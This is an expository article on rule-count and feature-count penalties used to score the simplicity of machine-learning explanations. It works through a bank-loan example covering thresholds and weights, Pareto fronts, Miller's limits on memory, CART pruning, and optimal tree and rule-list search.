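# Rule-count and feature-count penalties for the simplicity of explanations, and their basis in Occam's razor

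## What is an explanation of a model, and what is counted in it?

An explanation of a machine-learning model shows a person how the model reaches its outputs. A rule-count or feature-count penalty lowers the explanation's score for every rule or input variable it uses beyond a set allowance. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) use such penalties, and plain counts of rules or variables, to compare explanations and to guide the programs that produce them. The usual justification is Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simpler of two hypotheses, other things being equal.

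A model here is a function that takes the values of features, which are input variables or quantities computed from them, and returns an output such as "approve" or "decline". A program fits the function to past cases, and the result may contain millions of adjustable numbers, so nobody can tell from looking at them how the model produces a given output. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) defines an explanation broadly as the information that the user receives from the model. That definition includes pictures, examples and text, but counting penalties apply mostly to sets of rules and lists of features with weights.

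### One loan model, explained twice

Suppose that a bank decides on loan applications with a model that has twenty input features. An analyst explains the model to the staff in three rules:

1. If the applicant has missed two or more payments in the past year, decline.
2. If debts exceed 40% of yearly income and the applicant has spent less than two years in the current job, decline.
3. If the applicant has missed at most one payment and debts are at most 40% of yearly income, approve.

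The obvious count is three rules. Someone who counts conditions instead gets five, because the second and third rules have two each. Someone who counts features gets three: missed payments, the ratio of debt to income, and years in the job. (The ratio counts once here, although it comes from two inputs.)

A second analyst explains the model's decision on one declined applicant with a list of weights. A negative weight means the feature pushed towards "decline". The debt ratio has a weight of −0.45, missed payments −0.30, years in the job −0.15 and savings +0.02. Every other feature has a weight of zero. This explanation has no rules to count, but it has four features with non-zero weights, or three if the analyst ignores weights smaller than 0.05 in magnitude. Researchers call a list with few non-zero weights sparse.

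A clerk can use the rules to work out the output for the next applicant. Subhash and colleagues point out, however, that a list of feature weights does not by itself show how to compute an output from an input. To get a prediction from such a list, researchers commonly run the model again with the listed features at their real values and all the others at some baseline value.

### Readable models and surrogates

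The three rules could relate to the bank's decisions in two ways. The bank may make its decisions by running the rules on a computer. The rules are then the model, and Subhash and colleagues write this case as E(f) = f, meaning that the explanation E of the model f is f itself. Alternatively, the bank may run a large neural network, and the analyst may have searched for a few rules that imitate it. The rules are then a surrogate, a simple model that serves as the explanation of a complex one.

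A set of rules can be a model or an approximation of one, and the rules alone don't show which. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) builds sets of independent if-then rules that make the predictions themselves. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) uses a small number of compact rule sets as a surrogate for any classifier whose workings are hidden from the user. Its method optimizes the rules for agreement with the original classifier and ease of reading at the same time.

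A surrogate can be wrong about the model it describes, which is why it needs a measure of agreement. The common one is fidelity: how often the explanation gives the same output as the model. *CGXplain* (2023), which presents a method for extracting rules from neural networks, defines it for a network f and a surrogate g as

fidelity = (number of inputs x for which g(x) = f(x)) / (number of inputs tried).

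If the bank's network and the three rules agree on 920 of 1,000 applications, the fidelity of the rules is 0.92. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares outputs with what happened. A surrogate that reproduces all of the network's outputs, including its mistakes about who will repay, has perfect fidelity.

A surrogate can also match a network's outputs while relying on different features. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of automatic measures for grading explanations, therefore separates agreement on outputs ("output faithfulness") from agreement on how the outputs are reached ("internal faithfulness"). The review found 34 publications that propose measures of output faithfulness and only three that propose measures of internal faithfulness.

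An explanation's size needs to be considered together with its fidelity, because a small explanation can be inaccurate. Suppose that the network approves 700 of the 1,000 applications. The single rule "approve everyone" has no conditions and uses no features, and its fidelity is still 0.70. Counting rules or features would not reveal any fault in it. Dembinsky and colleagues give a similar case, an explanation that names the same concept whatever the input. It is as brief and stable as an explanation can be, but very unlikely to be correct.

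### Rule lists, decision sets and decision trees

Most counting measures apply to three kinds of rule-based model. All three are considered "interpretable", although Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023) observe in *No silver bullet* that the word has no rigorous definition. In each kind, a rule has the form "if these conditions hold, then this output", and it fires when an input meets all its conditions.

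A decision set is an unordered collection of rules. The bank's three rules form one and, as is typical, they don't cover every input. No rule fires for an applicant with no missed payments, debts at 50% of income and ten years in the same job. The usual fix is a default rule ("otherwise, approve"). A worse problem is that two rules with different outputs can fire on the same input, leaving the set without a single answer. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev knew of no learning method that guarantees both that rules never conflict in this way and that every possible input gets an answer.

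A rule list, also called a decision list, avoids the conflict by putting the rules in order and letting the first one that applies decide. The bank could write: if the applicant has missed two or more payments, decline; else, if debts exceed 40% of income and the applicant has spent less than two years in the job, decline; else approve. However, a reader cannot interpret a later rule by itself. *Interpretable machine learning for identifying ICU readmission risk in subgroups* illustrates this with a list that classifies animals: if it has feathers, it is a bird; else, if it has two legs, it is a chimpanzee. The second rule makes sense only if the reader remembers that the first has already excluded birds. *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) reports a general view that unordered sets are easier to interpret than lists because their structure is flatter.

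A decision tree starts with one question at a single node, the root. Each answer leads along a branch to another question or to a leaf, which holds the output. Each path from the root to a leaf is one rule, with the answers along the way as its conditions and the leaf as its output. Every leaf ends exactly one path, so the number of leaves equals the number of rules, as *Greedy Algorithm for Deriving Decision Rules from Decision Tree Ensembles* notes. A tree for the bank would start with missed payments, then move to debts and then to years in the job. It needs no default, because every applicant follows exactly one path.

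With the default rule in place, all three versions give the same decision for every possible applicant. Their counts differ all the same:

| Version of the bank's rules | Rules | Conditions in all | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision set | 3, plus a default | 5 | 3 |
| Rule list | 2, plus a default | 3 | 3 |
| Decision tree | 4 (one per leaf) | 9 | 3 |

Anyone who compares two explanations by their number of rules therefore has to put them in the same form first. Even then, some conditions may not affect the output. The applicant with no missed payments, debts at 50% and ten years in the job follows a path with three conditions, but the one about debts is unnecessary because the tree approves anyone with so few missed payments and so long in the job, whatever their debts. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that a path through a tree can contain arbitrarily many features that are unnecessary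 in this way.

### How researchers measure size

The review by Dembinsky and colleagues gives an indication of how common such counts are. From 1,459 papers, they kept 362 that proposed a new automatic measure of explanation quality or a variant of one, and sorted the measures into 41 groups by what they measure. The group called "explanans size" (the explanans is the information that does the explaining) includes 51 publications, the oldest from 1995. Only two groups are larger. Comparison with a known correct answer has 119 publications, and tests of how altering the features an explanation picks out affects the model's output have 75. The median group has five. These figures exclude papers that only used an existing measure, so they show how often researchers have proposed ways to measure size, but give little indication of how often anyone reports it.

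Researchers count different things depending on the form of the explanation. For rules, the review lists the number of rules and the number of conditions per rule. For trees, it lists depth, nodes and leaves. The bank's tree has a depth of three, seven nodes and four leaves. For feature weights, the simplest measure is the number of nonzero weights (the L0 norm), and a common alternative counts only weights above some cut-off. Other researchers avoid a cut-off by using entropy or the Gini index, which measure how concentrated the weight is on a few features. For text, the measure is the number of words or sentences. A few papers use file size in bytes, which works for any form, on the assumption that a sparse explanation compresses well.

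The same count can also describe one decision or a whole model. One rule with two conditions explains the bank's decision to an applicant declined under the second rule alone, but staff who want to know the bank's policy need all three rules. The online catalogue of measures from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) gives examples of both, and of researchers who take the average, sum or maximum number of conditions over a set of rules. *CGXplain* uses the sum, which gives the bank's decision set a size of five.

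Size is one of five groups that the review files under parsimony, the demand that an explanation be concise. The others are:

- overlap, or how often several rules cover the same input;
- cohesion, or whether the highlighted parts of an image or a time series lie close together;
- minimality, which applies to explanations by counterfactual, such as "the bank would have approved you with debts at 38% of your income", and covers both how many features change and by how much;
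- the amount of information about the raw input that the explanation retains, where less is better.

Dembinsky and colleagues treat all of these measures as proxies for how easily people understand an explanation. A short explanation should help, because people have limited mental capacity and struggle with too much information, but only a study with human readers can establish whether it does. They add that few measures of any kind have a clear threshold for a good score. Subhash and colleagues define the complexity of an explanation as the mental effort of understanding it, but find that the formulas in the literature all measure some form of size. How much size matters also depends on the reader. In their examples, a loan applicant may lack the time for a complicated description, while a scientist seeking discoveries may gladly work through a long one.

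### Why anyone would want a low count

Three different reasons could lead someone to prefer the explanation with fewer rules or features:

- It may be more likely to be true of whatever it describes.
- It may predict better, that is, make fewer errors on new cases.
- It may be easier for a person to read and use.

A clerk may find a bank's three rules for loan decisions easy to recite even if they misdescribe the network that makes the decisions, and a model with hundreds of rules may predict repayment very well although nobody can hold it in mind. Writers often conflate ease of understanding with accurate description and predictive success. *Better Metrics for Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Rosenfeld, 2021) proposes a penalty for each rule or feature above a threshold. Within a page, it appeals to an orderly world that simple rules can capture, a standard analysis of prediction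 error, and the clarity users gain from seeing fewer features.

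## How does a penalty with a threshold and a weight work?

Rosenfeld's penalty starts from a measure of performance, such as accuracy, and subtracts a fixed amount for every rule above an allowance:

score = performance − λ × max(0, size − c)

The size is the number of rules in the explanation. The threshold c is the largest size that carries no penalty, and the weight λ (lambda) is the performance deducted for each rule above it. The term max(0, size − c) is the number of rules above the threshold, or zero if there are none, so an explanation with c or fewer rules gets neither a penalty nor a bonus.

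Rosenfeld calls this measure R and sets the threshold c to 1 by default. In his example, the weight λ is 0.005 and the explanation has five rules. Four rules are above the threshold, so the penalty is 4 × 0.005 = 0.02, and a model with an accuracy of 0.95 would score 0.93. If c is 5 instead, the penalty begins with the sixth rule.

Another of his measures, F, uses the same formula but takes the number of input features as the size. Rosenfeld expects R to be most useful for models that people can read, such as decision trees, and he designed F for explanations that pick out the important features of a more complex model. A feature computed from several others counts as one, as long as the intended user understands it equally well. For example, each edge in an image could count as one feature, although it is computed from many pixels.

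The paper describes F both as the number of features in the explanation and as the number of inputs to the model. For a surrogate, the two can differ widely. Suppose the bank's network has twenty inputs and the three rules that imitate it use only three of them. With λ = 0.005 and c = 1, the penalty is 0.01 if F counts the features in the rules and 0.095 if it counts the network's inputs.

When the explanation is a surrogate, it is also unclear whether to subtract the penalty from the network's accuracy or from the explanation's fidelity. The network's accuracy is the same whichever explanation the bank prints, so if the analyst subtracted the penalty from accuracy, no explanation could outscore the single rule "approve everyone". If the analyst subtracts it from fidelity instead, "approve everyone" scores 0.70 and the three rules score 0.92 − 0.01 = 0.91.

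Rosenfeld published the idea in a conference track for speculative proposals. The paper reports no experiment, so it gives no evidence that a weight of 0.005, or any other, ranks explanations by how useful people would find them. It also proposes D, the difference in performance between an opaque model and the best transparent one, and S, the stability of an explanation under small random changes to the data. DFKI's catalogue of measures lists 21 works from 1995 to 2021, including Rosenfeld's, that count rules or the conditions in them. None has become a standard, and Watanabe and Dengel (2025) still found no agreement in the field on which measures to use or how to apply them.

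### Scoring three sets of rules

Suppose that the bank can choose among three sets of rules, any of which would make the loan decisions by itself. Set A has 3 rules and an accuracy of 93%, set B has 8 rules and 95.5%, and set C has 20 rules and 97%. Their scores depend on λ and c as follows:

| Setting | A (3 rules) | B (8 rules) | C (20 rules) | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.930 | 0.955 | 0.970 | C |
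| λ = 0.005, c = 1 | 0.920 | 0.920 | 0.875 | A and B tie |
| λ = 0.005, c = 5 | 0.930 | 0.940 | 0.895 | B |
| λ = 0.001, c = 1 | 0.928 | 0.948 | 0.951 | C |

With λ = 0.005 and c = 1, A loses 0.01 and B loses 0.035, so both score 0.92. Raising the threshold to 5 removes A's penalty and leaves B with three penalized rules, so B moves ahead. Lowering the weight to 0.001 makes the penalty for C's extra length smaller than its gain in accuracy.

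To find the weight at which two models tie, take a smaller model X and a larger model Y, both with more than c rules, and subtract one score from the other:

score(Y) − score(X) = performance(Y) − performance(X) − λ × (size(Y) − size(X))

The threshold has dropped out. Both models get the same c rules free, so the exemption raises both scores by the same amount, λ × c. The two tie when the difference is zero, which gives the break-even weight:

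λ = (performance(Y) − performance(X)) / (size(Y) − size(X))

This ratio is 0.025 / 5 = 0.005 between A and B, and 0.015 / 12 = 0.00125 between B and C. So with c = 1, A scores highest at weights above 0.005, B at weights between 0.00125 and 0.005, and C at weights below 0.00125.

The threshold affects a comparison only when at least one of the models is smaller than c. With c = 5, A's score stays at 0.93 whatever the weight, and B has three penalized rules, so the break-even weight between A and B rises to 0.025 / 3, or about 0.0083. The break-even weight between B and C is still 0.00125. With c = 8, B also has no penalty, so A cannot come first at any weight. With c = 20, none of the three models is penalized, so C always comes first.

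Rosenfeld's default of c = 1 never changes a ranking, because every explanation has at least one rule and so every score rises by the same λ.

### The weight as a price

The weight sets how much accuracy each extra rule must add to be worth including. At λ = 0.005, a rule must correct more than five decisions in every thousand. Rudin (2018) interprets the weight in her own formula the same way in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, where λ = 0.01 means giving up 1% of accuracy on the training data to reduce the model's size by one.

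Each rule above the threshold adds the same penalty. At λ = 0.005 and c = 1, the twentieth rule lowers the score as much as the second, and even a perfectly accurate model has a negative score once it has more than 201 rules. The penalty per rule also stays the same however much data the model is based on, whereas some penalties from statistics shrink as the data grow.

The effect of a given weight depends on how performance is measured, so a weight chosen for one measure can't simply be reused for another. If 20 of every 1,000 applicants fail to repay, approving everyone is 98% accurate, and no other set of rules can add more than 0.02 to that. At λ = 0.005 and c = 1, no set of five or more rules can outscore "approve everyone", even if it makes no mistakes. An extra rule that declines two of the 20 bad applicants and nobody else raises accuracy by 0.002, less than the 0.005 penalty it adds.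 If the bank instead measures performance by the share of bad applicants it declines, the same rule adds 0.10, twenty times the penalty.

Some formulas avoid a price per rule by first converting size to a scale from 0 to 1, but this only hides the price. Freitas (2004), in *A Critical Review of Multi-Objective Optimization in Data Mining*, discusses a formula that Cherkauer and Shavlik used in 1996 to choose features for a decision tree:

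quality = ¾ × accuracy + ¼ × (1 − (S + F) / 2)

Here S stands for the size of the tree and F for the number of features. Cherkauer and Shavlik calculated S by dividing the tree's size by the number of training examples. Freitas points out that they could equally have divided it by the size of the largest tree found so far, and that no mathematical proof could show either choice to be best. An increase in S lowers quality by one-eighth of that increase, and accuracy must rise by one-sixth of the increase to compensate. With 1,000 training examples, one more node therefore requires a gain in accuracy of 1/6,000, or about 0.00017. If they divided by the size of the largest tree instead, and that tree had 50 nodes, the required gain would be 1/300, or about 0.0033, which is twenty times as large.

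### Charging for rules and features together

Cherkauer and Shavlik's formula penalizes both the tree's size and its features. Rosenfeld also suggests combining his measures into composite scores, but he does not say how to weight them.

The difficulty is that rules and features tend to increase together. Suppose the analyst adds a fourth rule to the bank's three: "if the applicant has savings of less than one month's pay, decline". The explanation gains a rule and a feature, because no other rule mentions savings. With a weight of 0.005 on each count, and both counts already above their thresholds, the addition raises the penalty by 0.01. A fourth rule about missed payments would raise it by only 0.005, because the explanation already uses that feature.

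Someone could defend the higher penalty on the grounds that a new feature adds work of its own, since the clerk has to learn what it means and the bank has to collect it from every applicant. In that case, the two penalties cover different kinds of work and both should stay. But if each weight is meant to cover the whole effort of understanding one more complication, the analyst has counted the savings rule twice. Halving both weights would be a crude correction, since it would also halve the penalty for a rule that adds no new feature.

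### Doing without the threshold, or without the weight

Rudin's formula has no threshold. It selects the model that minimizes

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × size

Accuracy is 1 minus the share misclassified, so minimizing this sum is the same as maximizing accuracy − λ × size, which is Rosenfeld's score with c = 0. At Rosenfeld's default threshold of 1, his formula and Rudin's rank any set of explanations identically if they use the same weight and the same measure of accuracy, even though he presents the threshold as his departure from Rudin. Only a threshold of 2 or more can change the ranking.

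Rudin and Rosenfeld use the formula for different purposes. Rudin uses it to build a model, with a program that searches a family of rule lists or trees for the one with the lowest sum. She measures size by the number of leaves in a tree, rules in a list or terms in a points-based score. A list of three if-then rules has size 3, not counting its closing "else". She also argues that for important decisions the rules should be the model itself, which removes any doubt about which model's performance to measure. Rosenfeld proposes his score for grading explanations of any kind, including surrogates.

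A hard cap has a size limit and no weight. The analyst rejects every explanation above the limit and takes the best of the rest. The three methods can disagree about the same sets of rules:

| Method | Setting | A | B | C | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight only | λ = 0.005 | 0.915 | 0.915 | 0.870 | A or B |
| Threshold and weight | λ = 0.005, c = 5 | 0.930 | 0.940 | 0.895 | B |
| Hard cap | at most 5 rules | 0.930 | rejected | rejected | A |

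A threshold with a very high weight works like a hard cap. If λ is greater than 1, a single rule above the threshold lowers the score by more than any gain in accuracy could raise it, so the highest-scoring explanation is always within the threshold if there is one. At lower weights, an explanation above the threshold can still score highest if it is accurate enough.

A hard cap suits an abrupt limit, such as the space on a printed card, but it can be harsh elsewhere. With a cap of 8 rules, the bank would have to reject a 9-rule set with 99% accuracy and keep B, which has 95.5%. The form of the rules also matters more under a cap than under a weight. A cap of three would accept the bank's original rules as a decision set, which counts as three without the default, but reject them as a decision tree, which counts as four. A weight of 0.005 would put the two scores only 0.005 apart.

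Neither Rosenfeld's score nor a hard cap penalizes size up to the threshold. With a threshold of c = 5, an explanation with five rules and 93.0% accuracy outscores a single rule with 92.9%. That makes sense if readers find five rules as easy to understand as one. Otherwise, a weight without a threshold is better.

### Where the weight could come from

One way to set λ is to convert it into money. Suppose the bank handles 10,000 applications a year and a wrong decision costs it $2,000 on average. Raising accuracy from 0% to 100% is then worth $20 million a year, and 0.005 of that is $100,000. An analyst who chooses λ = 0.005 is in effect claiming that each rule costs the bank $100,000 a year in training, checking and explaining. A manager can judge whether that figure is realistic and lower λ if it is too high.

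Researchers rarely justify their weights in this way. In 2004 Freitas called this the "magic number" problem. He wrote that most weights came from vague intuition or trial and error, and that researchers often defended them by saying little more than that the values "were empirically determined". He repeated the objection in *The Case for Hybrid Multi-Objective Optimisation in High-Stakes Machine Learning Applications* (2024), arguing that people can easily say that accuracy matters more to them than size, but would struggle to say why the weights should be 0.8 and 0.2 rather than 0.67 and 0.33. Programs that learn rules can choose λ by testing many values on held-out data (cross-validation), but this finds the weight that gives the best predictions, which may not match how much accuracy a reader would give up to have one fewer rule.

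Rosenfeld suggests that user studies could set both c and λ. A study might give people explanations of different lengths and test how well they can work out the model's output from each. If they did equally well with up to six rules and then got steadily worse, c would be 6 and the rate of decline would suggest a value for λ. However, the study would measure the decline in mistakes or in seconds, while the penalty is subtracted from the model's accuracy. Someone would still have to decide how much accuracy to subtract for each mistake or second.

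This suggestion conflicts somewhat with Rosenfeld's aims, because he proposes his measures partly out of distrust of user studies. He argues that researchers may design a study to confirm what they already believe about an explanation, and that his measures "cannot suffer from any confirmation bias" because they do not depend on the task or on the method being graded. A count of rules is hard to manipulate, but an analyst who prefers A, B or C can find a weight that puts it first, and a reader who sees only the final score cannot tell. The measures prevent this bias only if the analyst fixes λ and c before seeing the candidates.

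### Showing the whole curve

An alternative to setting a weight is to report the best accuracy available at each size and let the user choose. In optimization theory, one model dominates another if it is better on at least one measure and no worse on the others. Suppose the bank also has a set D with 9 rules and 95% accuracy. B dominates D because it has fewer rules and is more accurate. No model dominates A, B or C, so these three form the Pareto front. Plotting their accuracy against their size shows the available trade-offs.

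A Pareto front can contain models that no choice of weights would rank first. Freitas's 2004 paper gives the example of an employer who scores three job candidates on machine learning and statistics. One candidate scores 9.5 and 5, another 7 and 7, and the third 5 and 9.5. No weighted sum of the two scores puts the balanced candidate first, although many employers would prefer that person.

The same thing can happen with rules. Suppose B's accuracy were 94% instead of 95.5%. B would still be on the front, since A is less accurate and C is longer. But with c = 1, B beats A only if λ is below 0.01 / 5 = 0.002, and beats C only if λ is above 0.03 / 12 = 0.0025. No weight satisfies both conditions, so B never comes first, even though a bank that can cope with eight rules but not twenty might well want it.

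Adding a threshold can put B first in this example. With c = 5 and λ = 0.003, A scores 0.930, B 0.931 and C 0.925. Because the penalty starts partway along the scale, it can select some compromises that a constant penalty per rule can never select. This is a better argument for a threshold than any Rosenfeld gives, although the analyst would have to choose the threshold without knowing in advance what the front looks like.

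The front also has drawbacks. Freitas points out in the 2024 paper that finding all of it would mean checking every possible model, so in practice programs return an estimate. They may also spend much of their time on models that nobody would use, such as a tiny one with very low accuracy. Someone still has to choose a model, which means deciding roughly how much accuracy to give up to remove a rule. If the bank picks B from the original three sets, its choice implies that removing a rule is worth between 0.00125 and 0.005 in accuracy.

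Freitas also discusses the lexicographic approach, which ranks the goals and sets a tolerance. The bank might put accuracy first but ignore differences of 0.02 or less. C is more accurate than B by only 0.015, so the two tie on accuracy, and B is preferable because it has fewer rules. B also beats A, because it is more accurate by 0.025, which is larger than the tolerance. Freitas considers this approach easier for users than choosing weights, though he accepts that critics find the tolerance just as arbitrary.

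Comparing models two at a time this way can produce a cycle. With a tolerance of 0.03, A beats B on size, B beats C on size, and C beats A on accuracy. The bank can avoid the cycle by comparing every model with the most accurate one, which is C. A then falls outside the tolerance, and B is the smallest model within it.

### Is seven a good threshold?

Rosenfeld says that a "magical number of around 7" might serve as c for both rules and features, but that the right value for each purpose needs further study. Rudin similarly says that people can handle at most 7 ± 2 "cognitive entities" at once. Both rely on an article by the psychologist George Miller.

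Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed experiments on several abilities. In some, people identified a single quality of a stimulus, such as the pitch or loudness of a tone, and could reliably tell apart about seven levels. Others tested immediate memory by asking people to repeat a list read aloud at one item per second. They could repeat about nine binary digits or about five one-syllable English words. Miller warned that it would be "a fundamental mistake" to treat such limits as signs of a single underlying process, and he suspected that the recurring seven was only a coincidence.

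In later work, *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, Cowan (2000) concludes from a wide range of experiments that the limit on memory is lower, at about four chunks, with averages between three and five. A chunk is a group of items that memory treats as one unit, such as the letters FBI for someone who knows the agency. The limit of four appears only when the experiment stops people from combining items into larger chunks and from rehearsing them silently, for example by making them repeat one word over and over.

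The number of items people can hold in memory also varies with the type of item. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites experiments in which people could hold around eight digits and nearly six concrete words, but only four or five colours and one or two shaded cubes.

None of these experiments tested people who were reading an explanation in front of them. Cowan excludes tasks in which the items stay visible during recall, because people can then reuse the same limited capacity. A clerk with the bank's rules on paper can do this too, by reading one rule, checking it against the application and moving on to the next.

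Miller made a similar point after learning that his number had become popular in the billboard industry. On a web page titled *The magical number seven, plus or minus two*, hosted by the information designer Edward Tufte, he recalls writing to the industry's journal in the early 1970s to explain that his limits concerned the identification of simple stimuli and immediate recall, and that neither has "anything to do with a person's capacity to comprehend printed text".

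Memory can still matter for explanations. A clerk who must apply the rules without looking at them has to remember them, and even someone with the rules in view may need to keep track of which conditions an applicant has met. Cowan thinks short-term memory probably matters for comprehension and problem-solving, but he means the larger amounts that people can retain when they are free to group and rehearse items.

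Even for a clerk working from memory, a limit of seven or four chunks would not translate directly into a number of rules. The bank's second rule has two conditions and an output, which a newcomer might have to store as separate items. An experienced loan officer might remember the whole rule under a single name, such as "overstretched and new in the job". Miller describes an experiment in which Sidney Smith taught people to group binary digits and rename each group, so that 101 became 5. After five or ten minutes of study, they could repeat longer strings than before, though the improvement was smaller than the researchers had expected.

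The choice between the two thresholds can still change which explanation ranks first. At λ = 0.01, B leads A by 0.945 to 0.930 with a threshold of 7, but A leads B by 0.930 to 0.915 with a threshold of 4. An analyst who bases either threshold on these memory experiments is using people's recall of spoken digits and words to decide how many printed rules the bank's staff should have to read.

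## How do learning methods build the count into their search?

The bank already had its three sets of rules, and the penalty only ranked them. A learning program first has to find such sets, among far too many to score one at a time. From 122 candidate "if" parts, it could build about 25 billion rule lists of up to five rules. Many programs therefore include the count in their objective, the quantity they try to minimize. The count then affects which explanations the program examines and which one it returns.

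### Growing a tree and cutting it back

CART, which Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone published in *Classification and Regression Trees* (1984), builds a decision tree greedily. At each node it tries every available question, picks the one that best separates the outputs, and repeats the procedure on each branch without revisiting earlier choices. The finished tree is usually too large, because some of its leaves fit accidents in the past data. CART then prunes the tree to minimize

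error + α × number of leaves

where α (alpha) does the same job as λ.

Suppose one branch of the bank's tree has four leaves and misclassifies 12 of 1,000 past applications, while a single leaf in its place would misclassify 18. The branch prevents six errors but adds three leaves, so it is worth keeping only if α is below 0.006 / 3 = 0.002. This is the break-even weight for replacing the branch with a leaf. Another branch has two leaves and prevents five errors, so its break-even weight is 0.005. CART calculates this weight for every branch, cuts the branch with the lowest weight, recalculates, and continues until only the root remains. This gives a sequence of ever smaller trees, each the best pruning of the original for some range of α.

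Errors on the past data can't be used to choose α, because more splits never increase them, so α = 0 would always score best. Breiman and colleagues use cross-validation instead. The program divides the data into, say, ten parts, grows a tree on nine of them, prunes it with each candidate α, and counts the errors on the tenth. It repeats this until each part has been held out once, then picks the α with the lowest average error.

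Often several trees do almost equally well. Suppose a tree with 12 leaves has the lowest cross-validated error, 7.4%, while a tree with four leaves has 8.0% and one with two leaves has 9.5%. With 1,000 applications, the standard error of the 7.4% figure (its typical chance variation) is about 0.8 percentage points. The one-standard-error rule selects the smallest tree whose error is within one standard error of the lowest. The limit here is 8.2%, so the bank gets the tree with four leaves.

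The one-standard-error rule works like the tolerance in the lexicographic approach, except that the width depends on the amount of data. With 100,000 applications and the same error rates, the standard error would be about 0.08 points and the rule would keep all 12 leaves, though the staff would find them no easier to read than before. The rule favours small trees only where the data cannot distinguish them from larger ones.

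Some users skip this step and accept the software's default. The standard CART package for R sets its complexity parameter to 0.01, expressed as a fraction of the error of a tree with no splits. If that error is 30%, the penalty for each leaf is 0.003.

### Searching for the best tree of all

Pruning can only remove parts of the tree that the greedy stage grew, and that stage can miss a good tree when two features are informative only in combination. Suppose that salaried applicants repay long loans and default on short ones, that self-employed applicants do the opposite, and that all four groups are the same size. Knowing only the job or only the length of the loan leaves the odds of repayment at 50:50. A greedy program that makes a split only when it raises accuracy by more than λ therefore stops at the root, with an error of 0.5. A tree with four leaves makes no errors, and at λ = 0.01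 its total is 0.04, compared with 0.51 for the single leaf.

CART can make a split that brings no immediate gain, so it might start with one of the two useful features by luck, and the next split would then reveal the pattern. But with hundreds of irrelevant features, one of those would probably look slightly better by chance. Babbar, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second*, prove that for any depth limit there are data on which a purely greedy method is barely more accurate than random guessing, while their own method is almost perfect. The difference is smaller on real data. They cite comparisons in which the best possible trees were one to two percentage points more accurate than greedy ones on average, and up to ten points more accurate on some datasets.

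Exact methods look among all trees up to a chosen depth for the one that minimizes Rudin's formula, with size measured by the number of leaves. The fastest use branch and bound: they calculate the lowest and highest totals that each part of the search could lead to and abandon parts that cannot contain the best tree.

The penalty supplies some of these limits before the program tries any split. Suppose that λ = 0.01 and that 60 of the 1,000 applicants reach a node, eight of whom have a different outcome from the rest. A leaf at that node would have a loss of 0.018, with 0.01 for the leaf itself and 0.008 for its eight errors. Any split would create at least two leaves and have a loss of at least 0.02, even if it removed every error, so the program can make the node a leaf without testing any feature. It can compare features in a similar way. If the lowest possible loss from splitting on savings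 is higher than the highest possible loss from splitting on debts, the program can drop savings at that node.

Exact search still becomes slow as trees deepen. According to Babbar and colleagues, the number of subproblems grows in the worst case as (2k)^d, where k is the number of yes-or-no features and d is the depth. With 100 features and a depth of five, that is 320 billion, and each further level multiplies the figure by 200.

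Babbar and colleagues found that trees close to the optimum tend to make greedy choices near the leaves but not near the root. Their method, SPLIT, therefore tries all combinations of splits down to a "lookahead" depth and assumes greedy choices below it. Once it has chosen the top of the tree, it can replace the greedy lower parts with the best subtrees for the cases that reach them. For trees of depth five, a lookahead depth of two is fastest. On bicycle rental data, SPLIT took around 10 seconds, compared with around 1,000 for the exact method GOSDT, and a simpler variant of SPLIT usually took about one second. The penalized error on new cases was similar.

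*Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (September 2026) speeds up the search in other ways. It merges records that are identical once their features are reduced to yes-or-no answers, and weights each merged record by the number it replaces. For a fixed set of candidate features, merging made the search 8.2 times as fast on average, and 121 times as fast in the best case, without changing which tree is optimal. The full method also uses a short list of candidate features, which it revises as it goes.

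Minimizing the sum returns one tree, but many others may have totals almost as low. Babbar and colleagues also built a program that collects all the trees it can find within a set distance of the lowest total. On home-equity loan data, with λ = 0.02 and a distance of 0.01 (half the penalty for one leaf), it returned 542 trees, 528 of which were actually within that distance. A slightly different λ or sample of borrowers could easily give another of these trees the lowest total.

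### Rule lists and the least a rule must achieve

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, designed CORELS to find the rule list that minimizes the same sum that exact methods minimize for trees, except that it counts rules instead of leaves and excludes the default rule. The program first collects a pool of candidate "if" parts, then searches for the best ordered selection from the pool. Each rule gives the most common output among the cases it decides.

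The penalty implies a minimum achievement for every rule in the best list. Take any rule from that list and let a be the share of all cases that it decides correctly. Now delete it. The cases it used to decide pass to later rules or to the default. At worst, all of those it got right are now wrong, so the error rises by at most a. (The cases it got wrong cannot make things any worse.) The list is also one rule shorter, which saves λ. Therefore

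new total ≤ old total + a − λ

Every rule in the best list must correctly decide at least a share λ of the training cases. If a rule correctly decided a smaller share, removing it would give a list with a lower total. With λ = 0.01 and 1,000 training cases, each rule must correctly decide at least ten cases.

A rule that meets this minimum may still not be worth including. Suppose a rule decides 40 applications and gets 35 right, but the rules below it would have got 30 of the same 40 right. The rule adds only five correct decisions, or 0.005, so at λ = 0.01 the list is better without it. The minimum is useful because the program can check it as soon as it places a rule, before building the rest of the list. This is possible because the cases a rule decides depend only on the rules above it. If the rule falls short, the program discards every list that begins the same way. Moving the rule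 below additional rules doesn't help, since they can only take cases away from it.

Angelino and colleagues also use the penalty to discard unfinished lists in another way. Suppose the best complete list so far has three rules and an error of 7%, for a total of 0.10 at λ = 0.01. The program then reaches an unfinished list whose first four rules misclassify 5.5% of the cases. Even if the list classifies every remaining case correctly, its total will be at least 0.055 + 0.04 = 0.095, which could still beat 0.10. A fifth rule would raise that minimum to 0.105, which is too high. The program can therefore complete the four-rule list with a default prediction, score it, and skip all longer lists that start with those four rules.

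The same total limits how long the best list can be. Ten rules add 0.10 in penalties alone, so no list with more than ten rules can beat the current best. Before the search begins, the length is already limited to 1 / (2λ), or 50 rules at λ = 0.01, because a list with only a default prediction is wrong at most half the time.

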